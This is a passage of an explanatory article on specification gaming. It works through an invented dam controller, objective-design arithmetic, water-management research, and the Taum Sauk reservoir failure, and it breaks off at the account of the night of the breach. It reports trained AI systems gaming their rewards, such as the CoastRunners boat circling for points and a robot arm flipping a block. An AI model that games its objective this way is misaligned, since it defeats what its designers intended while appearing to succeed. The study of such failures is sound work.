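# Specification gaming by controllers, from the dam that floods a city to failures on record

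## Specification gaming and the dam example

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the outcome its author intended. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI) research, but the problem is older. It can occur wherever people hand over a task in writing, whether to a chemical plant's computer, a trading program or an employee with a rulebook.

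Suppose the owners of a dam above a city install a computer to control the gates and tell it to keep the water behind the dam at 50 metres. This works well for months. Then a storm sends far more water than usual into the reservoir. As the level starts to rise, the computer opens the gates until as much water leaves as enters. This keeps the level at 50 metres, but the river downstream overflows its banks and floods the city.

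No part of the dam broke. The computer's only target was to hold the water at 50 metres, which it did, and its instructions did not mention the city. The reservoir may even have had room above that level for part of the storm, but under the owners' instruction, using it would have counted as an error.

Engineers call the computer a controller, meaning a device, program or person that reads measurements and acts to bring a system to a desired state. The measurements come from a sensor, here a gauge in the reservoir. The value the controller has to hold, 50 metres, is the setpoint. The objective is the written statement of what the controller has to achieve. At this dam the objective is only the setpoint, but elsewhere it may be a rule, a score or a test to pass.

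The owners wanted water in the taps, a dam wall under no undue strain and dry streets. They cared about a steady level of 50 metres only because it was easy to measure and usually went along with all three. A measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about is called a proxy. In ordinary weather, keeping the level steady also gives the owners what they want, which is why the controller could run for months without anyone noticing a fault in its instructions. In the storm, keeping the level steady conflicts with what they want.

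### The definition and the boat race

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI laboratory DeepMind gave the standard definition, a behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. Most of their discussion concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm collected the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top.

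Krakovna and colleagues blame such cases on how people specified the task, not on the learning algorithm. Someone who only wants to test algorithms might even be pleased that the program found a new way to reach its objective, but someone who wants stacked blocks will not be. They also point out that a weak algorithm may miss a loophole that a very good one finds, and so end up closer to what the designer meant. On this view, writing the objective correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve.

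In the best-known case, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark.

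The trained program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the account, concluded that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants a program to do, so designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

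The boat and the dam both had a perfect, or at least excellent, result on paper and a bad one in fact, but the behaviour came from different sources. Training produced the boat's circling in a lagoon, which nobody at OpenAI had planned. The dam's designers wrote the rule that opens the gates when the level rises, and anyone who had thought about a storm could have predicted the flood from that rule.

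### What the objective leaves out

An older story about water and an incomplete instruction comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flood. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recast the spell as a computer program. Mickey writes a scoring function that rewards a full cauldron. The program predicts how high each action open to the broom would score and picks one that scores well.

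Soares found two mistakes in this. The scoring function omits everything else Mickey cares about. The program also maximizes its *expected* score, which makes a small chore endless. Suppose the program is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full and still has buckets to spare. Another bucket might raise that probability slightly, because the cauldron could have a leak or "full" could mean a little above the brim. So the broom keeps carrying water, even though extra buckets don't raise the score for a full cauldron.

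The dam controller shares only the incomplete objective. It compares a reading with a setpoint, moves a gate until the two match, and then stops. It does nothing more to make sure the level is right. The city still floods, so an incomplete objective can cause a disaster even when the controller is not clever. A cleverer controller can fail in more ways, including some its designer would not have thought of.

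The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Soares quotes, describes the omission in general terms. A system that optimises a function of $n$ variables, where the objective depends on only $k<n$ of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. At the dam, the objective depends only on the water level, so $k=1$. The remaining variables include the flow below the gates and the depth of water in the streets. The objective doesn't penalise any value of either, so the controller releases as much water as it needs to control the level during the storm.

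*Consequences of Misaligned AI* contains a formal model of the same situation. A person draws value from $L$ features of the world, the reward function covers only $J<L$ of them, and resources are limited. The dam example illustrates the limit on resources, because storm water that the reservoir does not hold goes into the river. Keeping the reservoir level perfectly steady therefore makes the river rise.

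*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two evaluations of the same behaviour. Let $\pi$ be a policy, a complete rule for what the controller does in each situation. $G_H(\pi)$ is how well the policy can be expected to do by the stated human objective, and $G_S(\pi)$ is how well it can be expected to do by the criterion that the designers specified. For the dam in a storm, $G_S$ is as high as possible and $G_H$ is very low. Such a gap reveals a possible defect in the criterion, but a designer who finds one on paper still has to ask whether the actual controller would settle on that policy.

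### Control engineers had the problem earlier

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician often described as the father of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that anyone who uses a machine whose operation people cannot effectively interrupt had better be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the purpose they really desire. HotNews.ro's *O problemă tehnologică teoretizată cu decenii în urmă a devenit realitate* has since quoted the passage in connection with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

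Trevor Kletz, a British specialist in industrial safety, was among the first to collect chemical engineers' experience with computers at real plants. He discussed the subject at a symposium on loss prevention in *Human Problems With Computer Control* (Kletz, 1982), and described incidents at computer-controlled plants in his book *Computer Control and Human Error* (Kletz, 1995). One case that engineers still cite is a British batch reactor, a vessel that makes a chemical one load at a time. Its computer had an instruction to hold everything steady when an alarm came in. This gives the operators time to look for the fault, but the chemical reaction continues after the valves stop moving. If the alarm arrives while the flow of cooling water is low, the computer keeps it low while the batch goes on producing heat.

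Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who had surveyed the young field in *Software safety* (1986), discussed the reactor again in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. Every component, including the software, worked as specified, but together they created a hazardous state. She argued that more reliable parts would not have helped, because none had failed.

That judgment rests on a strict definition. In engineering, a component fails when it cannot perform its intended function, which is defined by its requirements. A component that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, however bad the result. Leveson's other main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been given a requirement that treated such signals as a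 sign that the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

Leveson also distinguishes requirements from constraints. Requirements follow from a system's mission, and constraints limit the acceptable ways of pursuing it. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and keeping toxins away from bystanders is a constraint. The plant can make its product reliably while poisoning the neighbourhood. The owners of the dam wrote down a requirement (hold the level) and forgot a constraint (do not flood the city). The distinction also applies to human controllers. Some operators have averted accidents by ignoring procedures that were unsafe in the circumstances, and others have had accidents because they followed their instructions.

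The measurement can be at fault as well as the instruction. In *Control*, a chapter of his book *What Went Wrong?*, Kletz describes a water supply that a plant used for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff switched to another supply. One day somebody shut the supply off by mistake, but the water trapped in the line kept the pressure up, so the alarm did not sound. The instrument could detect low pressure as intended, but its designers had used pressure as a proxy for what they wanted to know, which was whether water was available.

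The chapter opens by quoting *Out of Control*, a publication of Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, which names inadequate specification as the main cause of control system failure. Leveson argues that accidents in which sound components interact badly are becoming more common as designs grow more complex, because nobody can plan for or test all the interactions any more. Neither statement means that most such accidents are specification gaming. A specification can be inadequate because it is vague or doesn't cover some situation, and then the controller may have no literal objective to satisfy. Still, engineers plainly knew about problems like the dam's long before anyone trained the boat that drove in circles.

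### Why people disagree about whether it already happens

Despite this history, people still argue over whether specification gaming happens in the real world, though the argument is mostly about AI. Almost all the examples that AI researchers had collected by 2023 came from demonstrations and toy environments, such as video games and simulated robots, rather than deployed systems. A sceptic can fairly say that a boat in a game shows what a training method may produce but is little evidence of how often that method causes harm in the real world.

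The shortage has a partial explanation. Rudner and Toner (2021) observe in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the crude cases, such as a simulated robot that exploits a bug to move in impossible ways, usually become obvious well before deployment. Developers fix them, and the public never sees them. The cases that get through would then be the slow and subtle ones, which appear only over long periods or at large scale and are much harder to prove.

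Rudner and Toner give two possible real-world examples of specification gaming. The first is social media recommendation systems, which aim at user engagement and appear to serve some users disinformation or extremist content because those users find it engaging. The objective is clearer than what the companies wanted, and Rudner and Toner write only that the ideal would "presumably" exclude radicalising people. The second is a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before, so the tool favoured applicants who resembled them and marked down résumés that contained words such as "women's". Amazon's engineers noticed this after several months. It's unclear how much the company used the tool, so it is a weak example of harm, but it is a good example of a proxy (resemblance to past hires) that had diverged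 from the aim (strong candidates).

More recent cases of AI agents cheating on their tasks come from settings very different from video games, though some of those accounts are also disputed. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as specification gaming, and asking the same questions about each case makes it easier to settle.

### Four questions for every case

1. Did the controller meet the stated objective?
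2. Did the author of the objective want the result?
3. Who or what found the behaviour: the designer's own rule, or search, learning or choice?
4. Was the controller a learned one, with behaviour that came from training and that nobody wrote by hand?

In a case of specification gaming, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. The "author" is whoever set the objective, who may not have built the controller. If a regulator writes a test and a manufacturer builds the machine that has to pass it, the regulator's intention is the one that matters.

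The remaining questions sort the cases by kind. The third includes "choice" to cover people, who can read a rule and decide to exploit its wording. The third and fourth questions need separate answers because a person may find a loophole in a machine's test and write the exploit into its software by hand. The behaviour then comes from intelligence, but the controller has learned nothing.

| Case | Objective met? | Result wanted? | What found the behaviour | Learned controller? |
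|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dam (invented) | Yes, level at 50 metres | No | The designers' own rule | No |
| Batch reactor | Yes, everything held steady on an alarm | No | The designers' own rule | No |
| Mars Polar Lander | Yes, engines off at the leg signal | No | The designers' own rule | No |
| Boat race | Yes, a score above human players | No | Trial and error in training | Yes |

If cases like the reactor count, specification gaming may have happened for as long as computers have run plants. Examples like the boat, but with real damage instead of a burning cartoon boat, are much rarer, so a reader looking for one may not be persuaded by the reactor.

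A broken part does not count as specification gaming, because it fails the first question. If the dam's gate motor burns out and the level rises to 53 metres, the controller has missed its setpoint, and rewording the objective would not have helped. An ordinary programming bug fails in the same way. If a programmer mixes up "open" and "close", the controller cannot hold the level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that an observed failure has to be traced to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before anyone blames the objective.

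Krakovna and colleagues include cases in which a system reaches its objective by exploiting a bug in its environment. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which worked because of a flaw in the simulator. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the task's environment, and that designers make such assumptions about real systems too.

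Learned controllers can also go wrong when the objective is correct. DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, because the goal it learned in training does not carry over as its designers hoped. This may look just like gaming from the outside, but gaming scores well on the objective as written. If the behaviour would not, rewriting the objective will not fix it.

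A case in which the sensor is wrong is harder to classify. The controller may hold the reading at exactly 50 metres while the water rises. Whether it has met its objective depends on whether the objective was the actual water level or the gauge reading, and people who write setpoints seldom specify which.

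## A worked example: writing the goal for a dam above a city

This example uses invented numbers to show what a different objective would have changed at the dam. The reservoir has a surface of 10 square kilometres and vertical sides, so each metre of level holds 10 million cubic metres of water. The setpoint is 50 metres, and the crest, or top of the dam, is at 53 metres. On an ordinary day the river adds 250 cubic metres per second (m³/s). The city floods when the gates release more than 500 m³/s. Then a storm sends 1,500 m³/s into the reservoir for 12 hours, or 43,200 seconds.

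If the gates release a steady $r$ m³/s throughout the storm, the rest of the water stays in the lake and raises it by $h$ metres:

$$h=\frac{43{,}200\,(1500-r)}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.00432\,(1500-r)$$

Holding back 100 m³/s for the whole storm therefore raises the lake by 43 centimetres. The equation is the same however the objective is worded, but the controller's choice of $r$ depends on the wording.

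### Holding the level

Under the original instruction the best result is $h=0$, so the gates release 1,500 m³/s, three times what the river can carry through the city. The 3 metres between the setpoint and the crest stay empty, although they could have held 30 million cubic metres, almost half of the water the storm brings.

A controller can flood the city without any AI. Suppose a one-line program releases 250 m³/s when the lake is at the setpoint, and another 100 m³/s for every centimetre the lake rises above it. When the storm arrives, the release passes 500 m³/s in under four minutes. After an hour it is above 1,450 m³/s and the lake has risen by about 12 centimetres. Engineers usually add a term that sums up past errors, which would bring the lake back down to the setpoint.

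A weather forecast wouldn't help this controller either. To make room for the storm, it would have to lower the lake beforehand, and its objective penalizes a lake at 49 metres as much as one at 51.

### A cap on the release

If we add the missing constraint that the release must never exceed 500 m³/s, whatever the controller would gain by it, the lake overflows the dam. The dam holds back 1,000 m³/s for 12 hours, enough to raise the lake by 4.32 metres. The crest is only 3 metres above the starting level, so water starts to run over it after 8 hours and 20 minutes.

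From that moment the gates no longer control how much water goes down the river. If the dam is made of earth, the overflow may wash it away and send much of the lake into the city at once, which is worse than the flood the rule was meant to prevent. The controller has obeyed its constraint throughout, but by adding that constraint to fix one omission, the owners exposed another.

### A price on flooding

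A penalty is softer. It adds a cost to the objective, and the controller may accept that cost in exchange for gains elsewhere. Suppose the owners tell the controller to choose the release, at 500 m³/s or above, that minimises

$$h^2+\lambda\,\frac{r-500}{100}$$

The first term penalizes a rise in the lake, and because of the square, a large rise adds far more to the penalty than a small one. The second adds $\lambda$ for every 100 m³/s beyond what the city can take. $\lambda$ therefore sets how much excess flow is as bad as a given rise in the lake.

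To find the best release, consider what another 100 m³/s would do. It lowers the lake by 0.432 metres, which cuts $h^2$ by roughly $2\times 0.432\,h=0.864\,h$, and it costs $\lambda$. The controller keeps opening the gates as long as the saving exceeds the cost, and stops when they are equal:

$$h=\frac{\lambda}{0.864}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the lake rises by 12 centimetres and the release is about 1,473 m³/s, so the city floods almost as badly as before, even though the objective now includes it. With $\lambda=2$, the lake rises by 2.31 metres and the release falls to about 964 m³/s, still nearly twice the safe flow. When $\lambda$ is above about 2.59, the lake rises past the crest. The formula has no term for the crest, so it treats a rise of 3.01 metres as only slightly worse than one of 2.99. From about $\lambda=3.73$ upwards, the release is down to 500 m³/s, and the penalty has the same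 effect as the cap.

So no value of $\lambda$ is good for this storm. The owners would also have had trouble telling which values are bad, because in ordinary weather the release never gets near 500 m³/s, so a controller with $\lambda=0.1$ behaves exactly like one with $\lambda=2$.

### The dam first, the city second

The owners could instead rank their objectives, so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are met. Protecting the dam comes first, because its collapse would also destroy the city, and protecting the city comes second. The manual in use at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, during the 2011 flood ranked objectives in a similar way.

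The controller now fills the lake to the crest and no further. Setting $h=3$ gives a release of about 806 m³/s, the lowest steady release that saves the dam. This does better than any penalty that also saves the dam, but the city still floods.

The controller can settle on 806 m³/s in the first minute only if it has a forecast that the storm will last 12 hours, and the owners haven't provided one. A controller that measures only the present level and inflow might release 500 m³/s for as long as it can, in case the rain stops. After 8 hours and 20 minutes the lake is full, and the controller has to release the whole inflow of 1,500 m³/s for the remaining 3 hours and 40 minutes. The flood is then as high as under the original instruction, but it starts more than eight hours later and lasts less than a third as long. This gives people time to leave, but the better objective can't do much more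 than that by itself.

### What a forecast adds

If the controller releases 500 m³/s throughout the storm, the reservoir has to take in 43.2 million cubic metres, but it has room for only 30 million. The other 13.2 million would take up 1.32 metres of lake level. If the controller lowers the lake by that much before the storm, to 48.68 metres, it can keep the release at 500 m³/s, and the water stops rising just as it reaches the crest.

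The river can carry only 500 m³/s, and the ordinary inflow already uses half of that. The gates can therefore release only 250 m³/s more than the inflow, so lowering the lake takes about 14.7 hours. Six hours' warning is still enough to lower it by 54 centimetres, which can cut the release during the storm from 806 m³/s to about 681 m³/s.

| Objective | Release in the storm | Highest level | City | Dam |
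|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 50 m | 1,500 m³/s | 50.00 m | Floods | Holds |
| Hold 50 m, release at most 500 | 500 m³/s until the lake is full | Above 53 m | Dry at first, then in danger | Overtopped |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1,473 m³/s | 50.12 m | Floods | Holds |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 964 m³/s | 52.31 m | Floods | Holds |
| Dam first, city second, length of storm known at its start | 806 m³/s | 53.00 m | Floods | Holds, no margin |
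| Dam first, city second, 14.7 hours' warning | 500 m³/s | 53.00 m | Dry | Holds, no margin |

The forecast helps only because the ranked objective lets the controller use it. A dam 1.32 metres higher would protect the city from this storm with the simple cap and no forecast. Rewriting the objective can stop a controller from wasting storage, but it can't add any, and some storms are too big for either the forecast or the higher dam. If the rain lasted 24 hours, the lake would have to start 5.64 metres below the setpoint, and the gates would need almost 63 hours to lower it that far.

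Operators of real dams face this problem too. In Homeland Security Newswire's *How Well-Managed Dams and Smart Forecasting Can Limit Flooding*, a former manager of flood control reservoirs in Iowa describes the choice between releasing water early, which raises the risk downstream, and holding it, which leaves less room if another storm follows. Early decisions offer the best chance of avoiding damage, because an operator who waits for the rain to fall may act too late. But forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the owners of the invented dam would lose 13.2 million cubic metres of drinking water in a false alarm.

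### When an omission is bound to do harm

The owners' first objective left out the city, but this mattered only when a storm came. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examine when an omission is certain to do harm eventually. In their model, the score covers only some of the features that a person values. The person's utility $U$ rises with every feature, and so does a function $C$. Only states of the world where $C\le 0$ are physically possible, so once $C$ reaches 0, more of one feature means less of another. A robot keeps changing the world to raise its score.

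Their first theorem is that if a robot eventually settles on a final state, every feature missing from the score is at its lowest possible value in that state. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resources to raise a feature that does count. The state would therefore not be final.

This may be harmless, since the lowest possible value of a feature isn't always a bad one. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the person down to that level or below if a missing feature can fall far enough, whichever incomplete score the robot received. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of states that are possible and at least that good is compact, which here means it doesn't stretch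 to infinity. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction has to make the world either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, it is enough for each feature to have diminishing returns, so that it yields less and less value for the resources it takes up, and eventually almost none.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the score covers only the first two. As the program optimises the score, total utility first rises, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two features the score covers, so good early results don't show that an objective is safe to keep optimising.

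Designers would struggle to list everything they care about, and the paper explains why with a comparison to contracts, which Hadfield-Menell had worked out with Gillian Hadfield in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Contracts rarely cover every situation, because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and writing down each case is expensive. Similarly, designers of AI systems make errors, some values are hard to measure, and engineering costs money.

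The trade-off at the centre of the proof applies to the dam, because each 100 m³/s sent towards the city brings the reservoir level 43 centimetres closer to the setpoint. But the conclusion that things get arbitrarily bad doesn't carry over, because the theorems assume that having more of something can always improve the score. The dam controller's score can't improve once the level is at 50 metres, so it never sends more water down the river than it needs to, and the size of the storm limits the damage.

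The paper also describes ways to avoid the problem. If the robot can leave every feature missing from its score as it was, any gain in the score is a real gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to build, since the list of things to leave alone is long and largely unknown. The invented dam adds a further difficulty. In their model the world can stay as it is, but in a storm it can't, because the lake will go over the crest if the dam keeps the river at its old flow.

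A person could also revise the score as the robot works. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might ruin a feature missing from the score for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Revision works better if the robot never wastes resources and the score always covers the features that currently yield the most value for the resources they use. Small steps are then guaranteed to help, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. A supervisor at the invented dam would have less than four minutes to respond between the start of the storm and the start of the flood.

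### Objectives in reservoir research

Some current research uses objectives nearly as bare as the invented owners' first one. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) includes a test problem in which a program manages a network of reservoirs with random rainfall and evaporation, and loses reward only for levels outside a desired range. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) uses five reservoirs that feed one another, and the program's only input from each is its distance from a target level. These are exercises for comparing algorithms, and nobody proposes to run a dam with them, but they show how naturally engineers start from the water level when they write a goal for a reservoir.

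*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola et al., 2025), a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, gives a fuller objective. Its dam environment uses daily records from Lake Como in northern Italy from 1946 to 2010. Once a day the program selects how much water to release, and its reward has five parts. In the formulas, $d_t$ is the demand for water on day $t$, $a_t$ the selected release, $r_t$ the actual release, and $r_{\min,t}$ the minimum required release.

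| Part of the reward | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Daily deficit | $-\max(d_t-\max(r_t-r_{\min,t},0),0)$ | Leaving demand unmet |
| Overflow | −1 above a threshold level, otherwise 0 | Letting the lake get too high |
| Starving | −1 below a threshold level, otherwise 0 | Letting the lake get too low |
| Wasted water | $-\max(r_t-d_t,0)$ | Releasing more than people need |
| Clipping | $-(a_t-r_t)^2$ | Asking for impossible releases |

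No part of the goal covers flooding downstream. The term for wasted water gives some protection by accident, because it penalizes large releases, but its purpose is to save water. The penalty for a given excess is the same whether the water floods a city or runs harmlessly to the sea.

How each penalty grows also matters. The penalty for overflow is 1 a day whether the lake is a centimetre or a metre too high, whereas the penalty for waste grows with every cubic metre. If the release is counted in m³/s and all the weights are equal, releasing 1 m³/s too much carries the same penalty as a day of overflow. Users can correct this by changing the weights, but they face the same choice as the invented owners did with $\lambda$. Salaorni and colleagues report no comparison of different weights. They trained a standard algorithm on 52 years of data and tested it on the other 13, where it did better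 than four simple rules, such as always releasing the maximum or following the recent average of demand. It was also much better at avoiding overflows.

Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, did vary a weight. They studied Ringkøbing Fjord on the Danish west coast, where operators work 14 gates by hand to keep the fjord between 0 and 25 centimetres above a reference height. High water damages homes, and low water dries out nesting sites. The researchers built a simulation of the fjord and used reinforcement learning to produce controllers for it. Each controller minimised a sum of four costs:

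- time outside the safe range, with a weight of 1,000,000 per minute
- changes to the gates, which wear out the machinery, with a weight of 20 each
- time when fish could have passed but the gates were closed, with a weight of 1 per minute
- the squared waiting times of boats, with a weight of 0.1

The Danish Coastal Authority requires a controller to meet all safety requirements before considering fish, boats or wear. The large first weight approximates this ranking by penalising one minute outside the range as much as 50,000 gate changes. Other safety rules are hard constraints. When the water levels on the two sides differ by more than a metre, the force could break the gates, so the simulation doesn't let the controller open them.

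The learned controllers kept the fjord's water level in the safe range all the time in three test periods of three days each. A fixed set of rules based on the authority's guidelines did so only 63 to 82 percent of the time, although it never missed the range by more than 2 centimetres. The comparison isn't quite fair to the rules, because the learned controllers were trained with a nearly perfect three-day forecast of the sea level and the rules used no forecast. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than from learning or the objective, as at the invented dam.

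The team then trained 900 controllers with safety weights from 10 to 1,000,000. Higher weights made boats wait longer (more than 40 minutes in the worst cases) and kept the gates closed to fish for more of the time. Lower weights did surprisingly little harm, as even the worst controller left the safe range only about 0.55 percent of the time, and by millimetres. Kristjansen and colleagues suggest 1,000 as a reasonable value, since almost all violations occurred below it. They leave the other weights open and call the choice "a political matter", because it depends on what the owner of the gates considers a good balance.

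Their objective also contains a proxy. The authority has no equipment to count fish, so it measures how long the gates are open when fish could swim through. A controller could get a perfect score on this measure even if no fish passed.

Designers can also choose not to set weights in advance. Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, simulated four dams on the Nile over 20 years and kept four objectives separate: irrigation in Egypt, irrigation in Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam and hydropower in Ethiopia. The output is a set of policies, none of which is better than another on every objective, and people can compare the trade-offs before choosing one. A specialised method from water management found 327 such policies on average. The best of three general learning methods found 41, which covered about two thirds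 as much of the range of good outcomes. Keeping objectives separate doesn't protect anything that isn't among them. The study mentions that Ethiopia's new dam may help to control floods in Sudan, but flooding is not one of its four objectives.

### What AI does at real dams

There appears to be no public account of a dam where AI moves the floodgates by itself. The Danish controllers have run only in simulation. At working dams, AI forecasts how much water is coming, and in some places it also recommends how much to release.

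Forecasting is the more established use. *大町ダムにおける AI を用いた流入量予測システムの構築について* (杉田 and 澤田) describes a neural network that predicts the inflow to Omachi Dam in Japan up to 76 hours ahead. That would be ample warning for the invented dam. But the network becomes less accurate in floods larger than any in its training data, which are the floods where a forecast matters most. The engineers therefore added a second network that estimates how far to trust the first, and a physical model of the catchment that they correct with live measurements.

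Advice on releases is closer to control. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in August 2026 on a system in the coastal city of Ningbo that updates its recommendations every five minutes. It calculates how much water to release, how much to store later and how much room will be left when the flood peaks. Dispatchers then adjust the releases. A full calculation for the river basin used to take five to ten minutes and now takes five to ten seconds. The report relies on state television and an engineer at the city's water planning institute, and it doesn't cover how good the recommendations were or how often dispatchers overruled them.

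The nearest thing to the invented controller is in Japan. The office that manages nine dams on the Tone River system has built software that uses reinforcement learning to propose the best operation during floods and low water. According to 黒岩 and 斎藤, in *ＡＩ技術を活用したダム管理の高度化検討について*, staff were using it on a trial basis to support their work. In *AI を活用したダム操作支援機能のシステム導入*, 樋田, 滝口 and colleagues describe testing and then installing a similar system for Shijushida and Gosho, two dams in the Kitakami basin that have to coordinate their releases in a flood. In Europe, Docter-Loeb (2026), in *Digital tools help hydropower plants respect nature while generating energy*, describes Di-Hydro, an EU-funded project whose tools let hydropower operators try out decisions on a virtual copy of their plant. Its developers don't intend to replace the operators.

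In all these places, a bad objective can affect the gates only if a person accepts the software's advice. This is a safeguard, because a dispatcher who sees a recommendation of 1,500 m³/s can consider the danger to the city even if the software has no term for it. But it may weaken with time. Both Japanese teams say they built their systems partly because there are fewer experienced dam staff, who are the people best placed to notice a wrong recommendation.

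## Controlling by a misleading gauge: Taum Sauk, 2005, and Three Mile Island, 1979

On the night of 13 December 2005, an ordinary control program with no AI was filling a mountaintop reservoir at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri. By morning the water had overflowed the wall, the dam had collapsed and the reservoir was empty. This is the closest real counterpart to the invented dam. The main difference is that the gauge at Taum Sauk read about four feet too low, while the one at the invented dam was accurate.

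Taum Sauk is a pumped storage plant. When demand for electricity is low, usually at night, two pumps lift water from a lower reservoir on the Black River to an upper one on top of Proffit Mountain. When demand is high, the water runs back down through the same machines and generates power. The upper reservoir could hold 4,350 acre-feet, or about 5.4 million cubic metres, inside a ring of piled rock more than a mile long.

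No river runs into the upper reservoir, so apart from rain only the pumps could overfill it. Some owners of such plants still build a spillway, an overflow channel big enough for everything the pumps can deliver, but Taum Sauk had none. Its safety therefore depended on measuring the water level and stopping the pumps in time, as Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) explain in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams, had appointed the three engineers to find the cause of the collapse. They also call the design unprecedented, because in daily use the water stood six to eight feet up a thin concrete wall on top of the rock. The wall was ten feet high and had sunk unevenly since 1963. The lowest point along its top was 1,596.99 feet above sea level.

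The control system measured the water level with three pressure sensors near the bottom of the reservoir, at an elevation of 1,500 feet. Because pressure rises with depth, a small industrial computer could convert the three readings to water levels, which it then averaged. It stopped the first pump when the average reached 1,592 feet and the second at 1,594 feet. Operators at another power station started the pumps remotely and could also stop them.

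### How the gauge came loose

The upper reservoir had leaked since it opened, and in autumn 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, covered its inner slope with a plastic liner. The old instruments had been bolted to the concrete underneath. AmerenUE did not want holes in the new liner, so its contractors put the new sensors in plastic pipes and attached the pipes to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope.

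The attachments were weak. *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis*, a report by Paul C. Rizzo Associates for AmerenUE, criticised the use of turnbuckles (threaded connectors) without a lock nut or anything else to stop them from turning. Several held by less than an inch of thread. Over time they unscrewed, and the flow of water pushed the pipes sideways. The sensor cables stayed fixed at the top of the wall, so a pipe that bowed sideways pulled its sensors up the slope, where they had less water above them. The computer still assumed the sensors were at 1,500 feet, so it calculated a lower water level from the lower pressure.

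The refit also halved the plant's safety margin, because the plant kept its old setpoint when it replaced an inaccurate gauge with an accurate one. Before 2004, the plant filled the reservoir to 1,596 feet on a scale attached to the wall. The wall had sunk by about a foot and taken the scale with it, so the real level was 1,595 feet. The new instruments showed true elevations, so the same setpoint put the water a foot higher and left one foot of wall above it at the lowest point instead of two.

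The first warning came on 25 September 2005, when the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. An internal email compared the sight to Niagara Falls. Two days later, with no waves, staff found the water four inches from the top of the wall while the instruments showed 1,596 feet. They took one sensor out of the average because its reading differed from the other two by a foot, and added 0.4 feet to the result. In the first week of October they discovered that the supports had failed and the pipes had bowed.

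According to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), staff understood that a bent pipe would make the reading too low. On 7 October they lowered the level at which the last pump would shut off from 1,596 to 1,594 feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", in the words of an internal email. A diver told them the pipes needed a new fastening system. The materials had arrived by late November, but AmerenUE had trouble booking the diver and postponed the repair to the spring of 2006. In the meantime, staff checked the actual water level by eye once a week.

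Some simple arithmetic shows how much protection the lower stop gave. If the gauge reads $d$ feet too low, the water is really at $1{,}594+d$ feet when the last pump stops. It spills over the lowest part of the wall before then if

$$1{,}594+d>1{,}596.99,\quad\text{that is, if } d>2.99$$

The old stop allowed an error of 0.99 feet, so the change did help, and it might have been enough if the pipes had stayed where they were. FERC calculated that a 100-foot length of pipe bowing sideways by 5 feet, roughly what the plant's superintendent saw in October, lifts the sensors by 0.44 feet. A 15-foot bow lifts them by 3.63 feet, more than eight times as much. The margin stayed at two feet while the supports kept coming apart.

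### The night of 13 December

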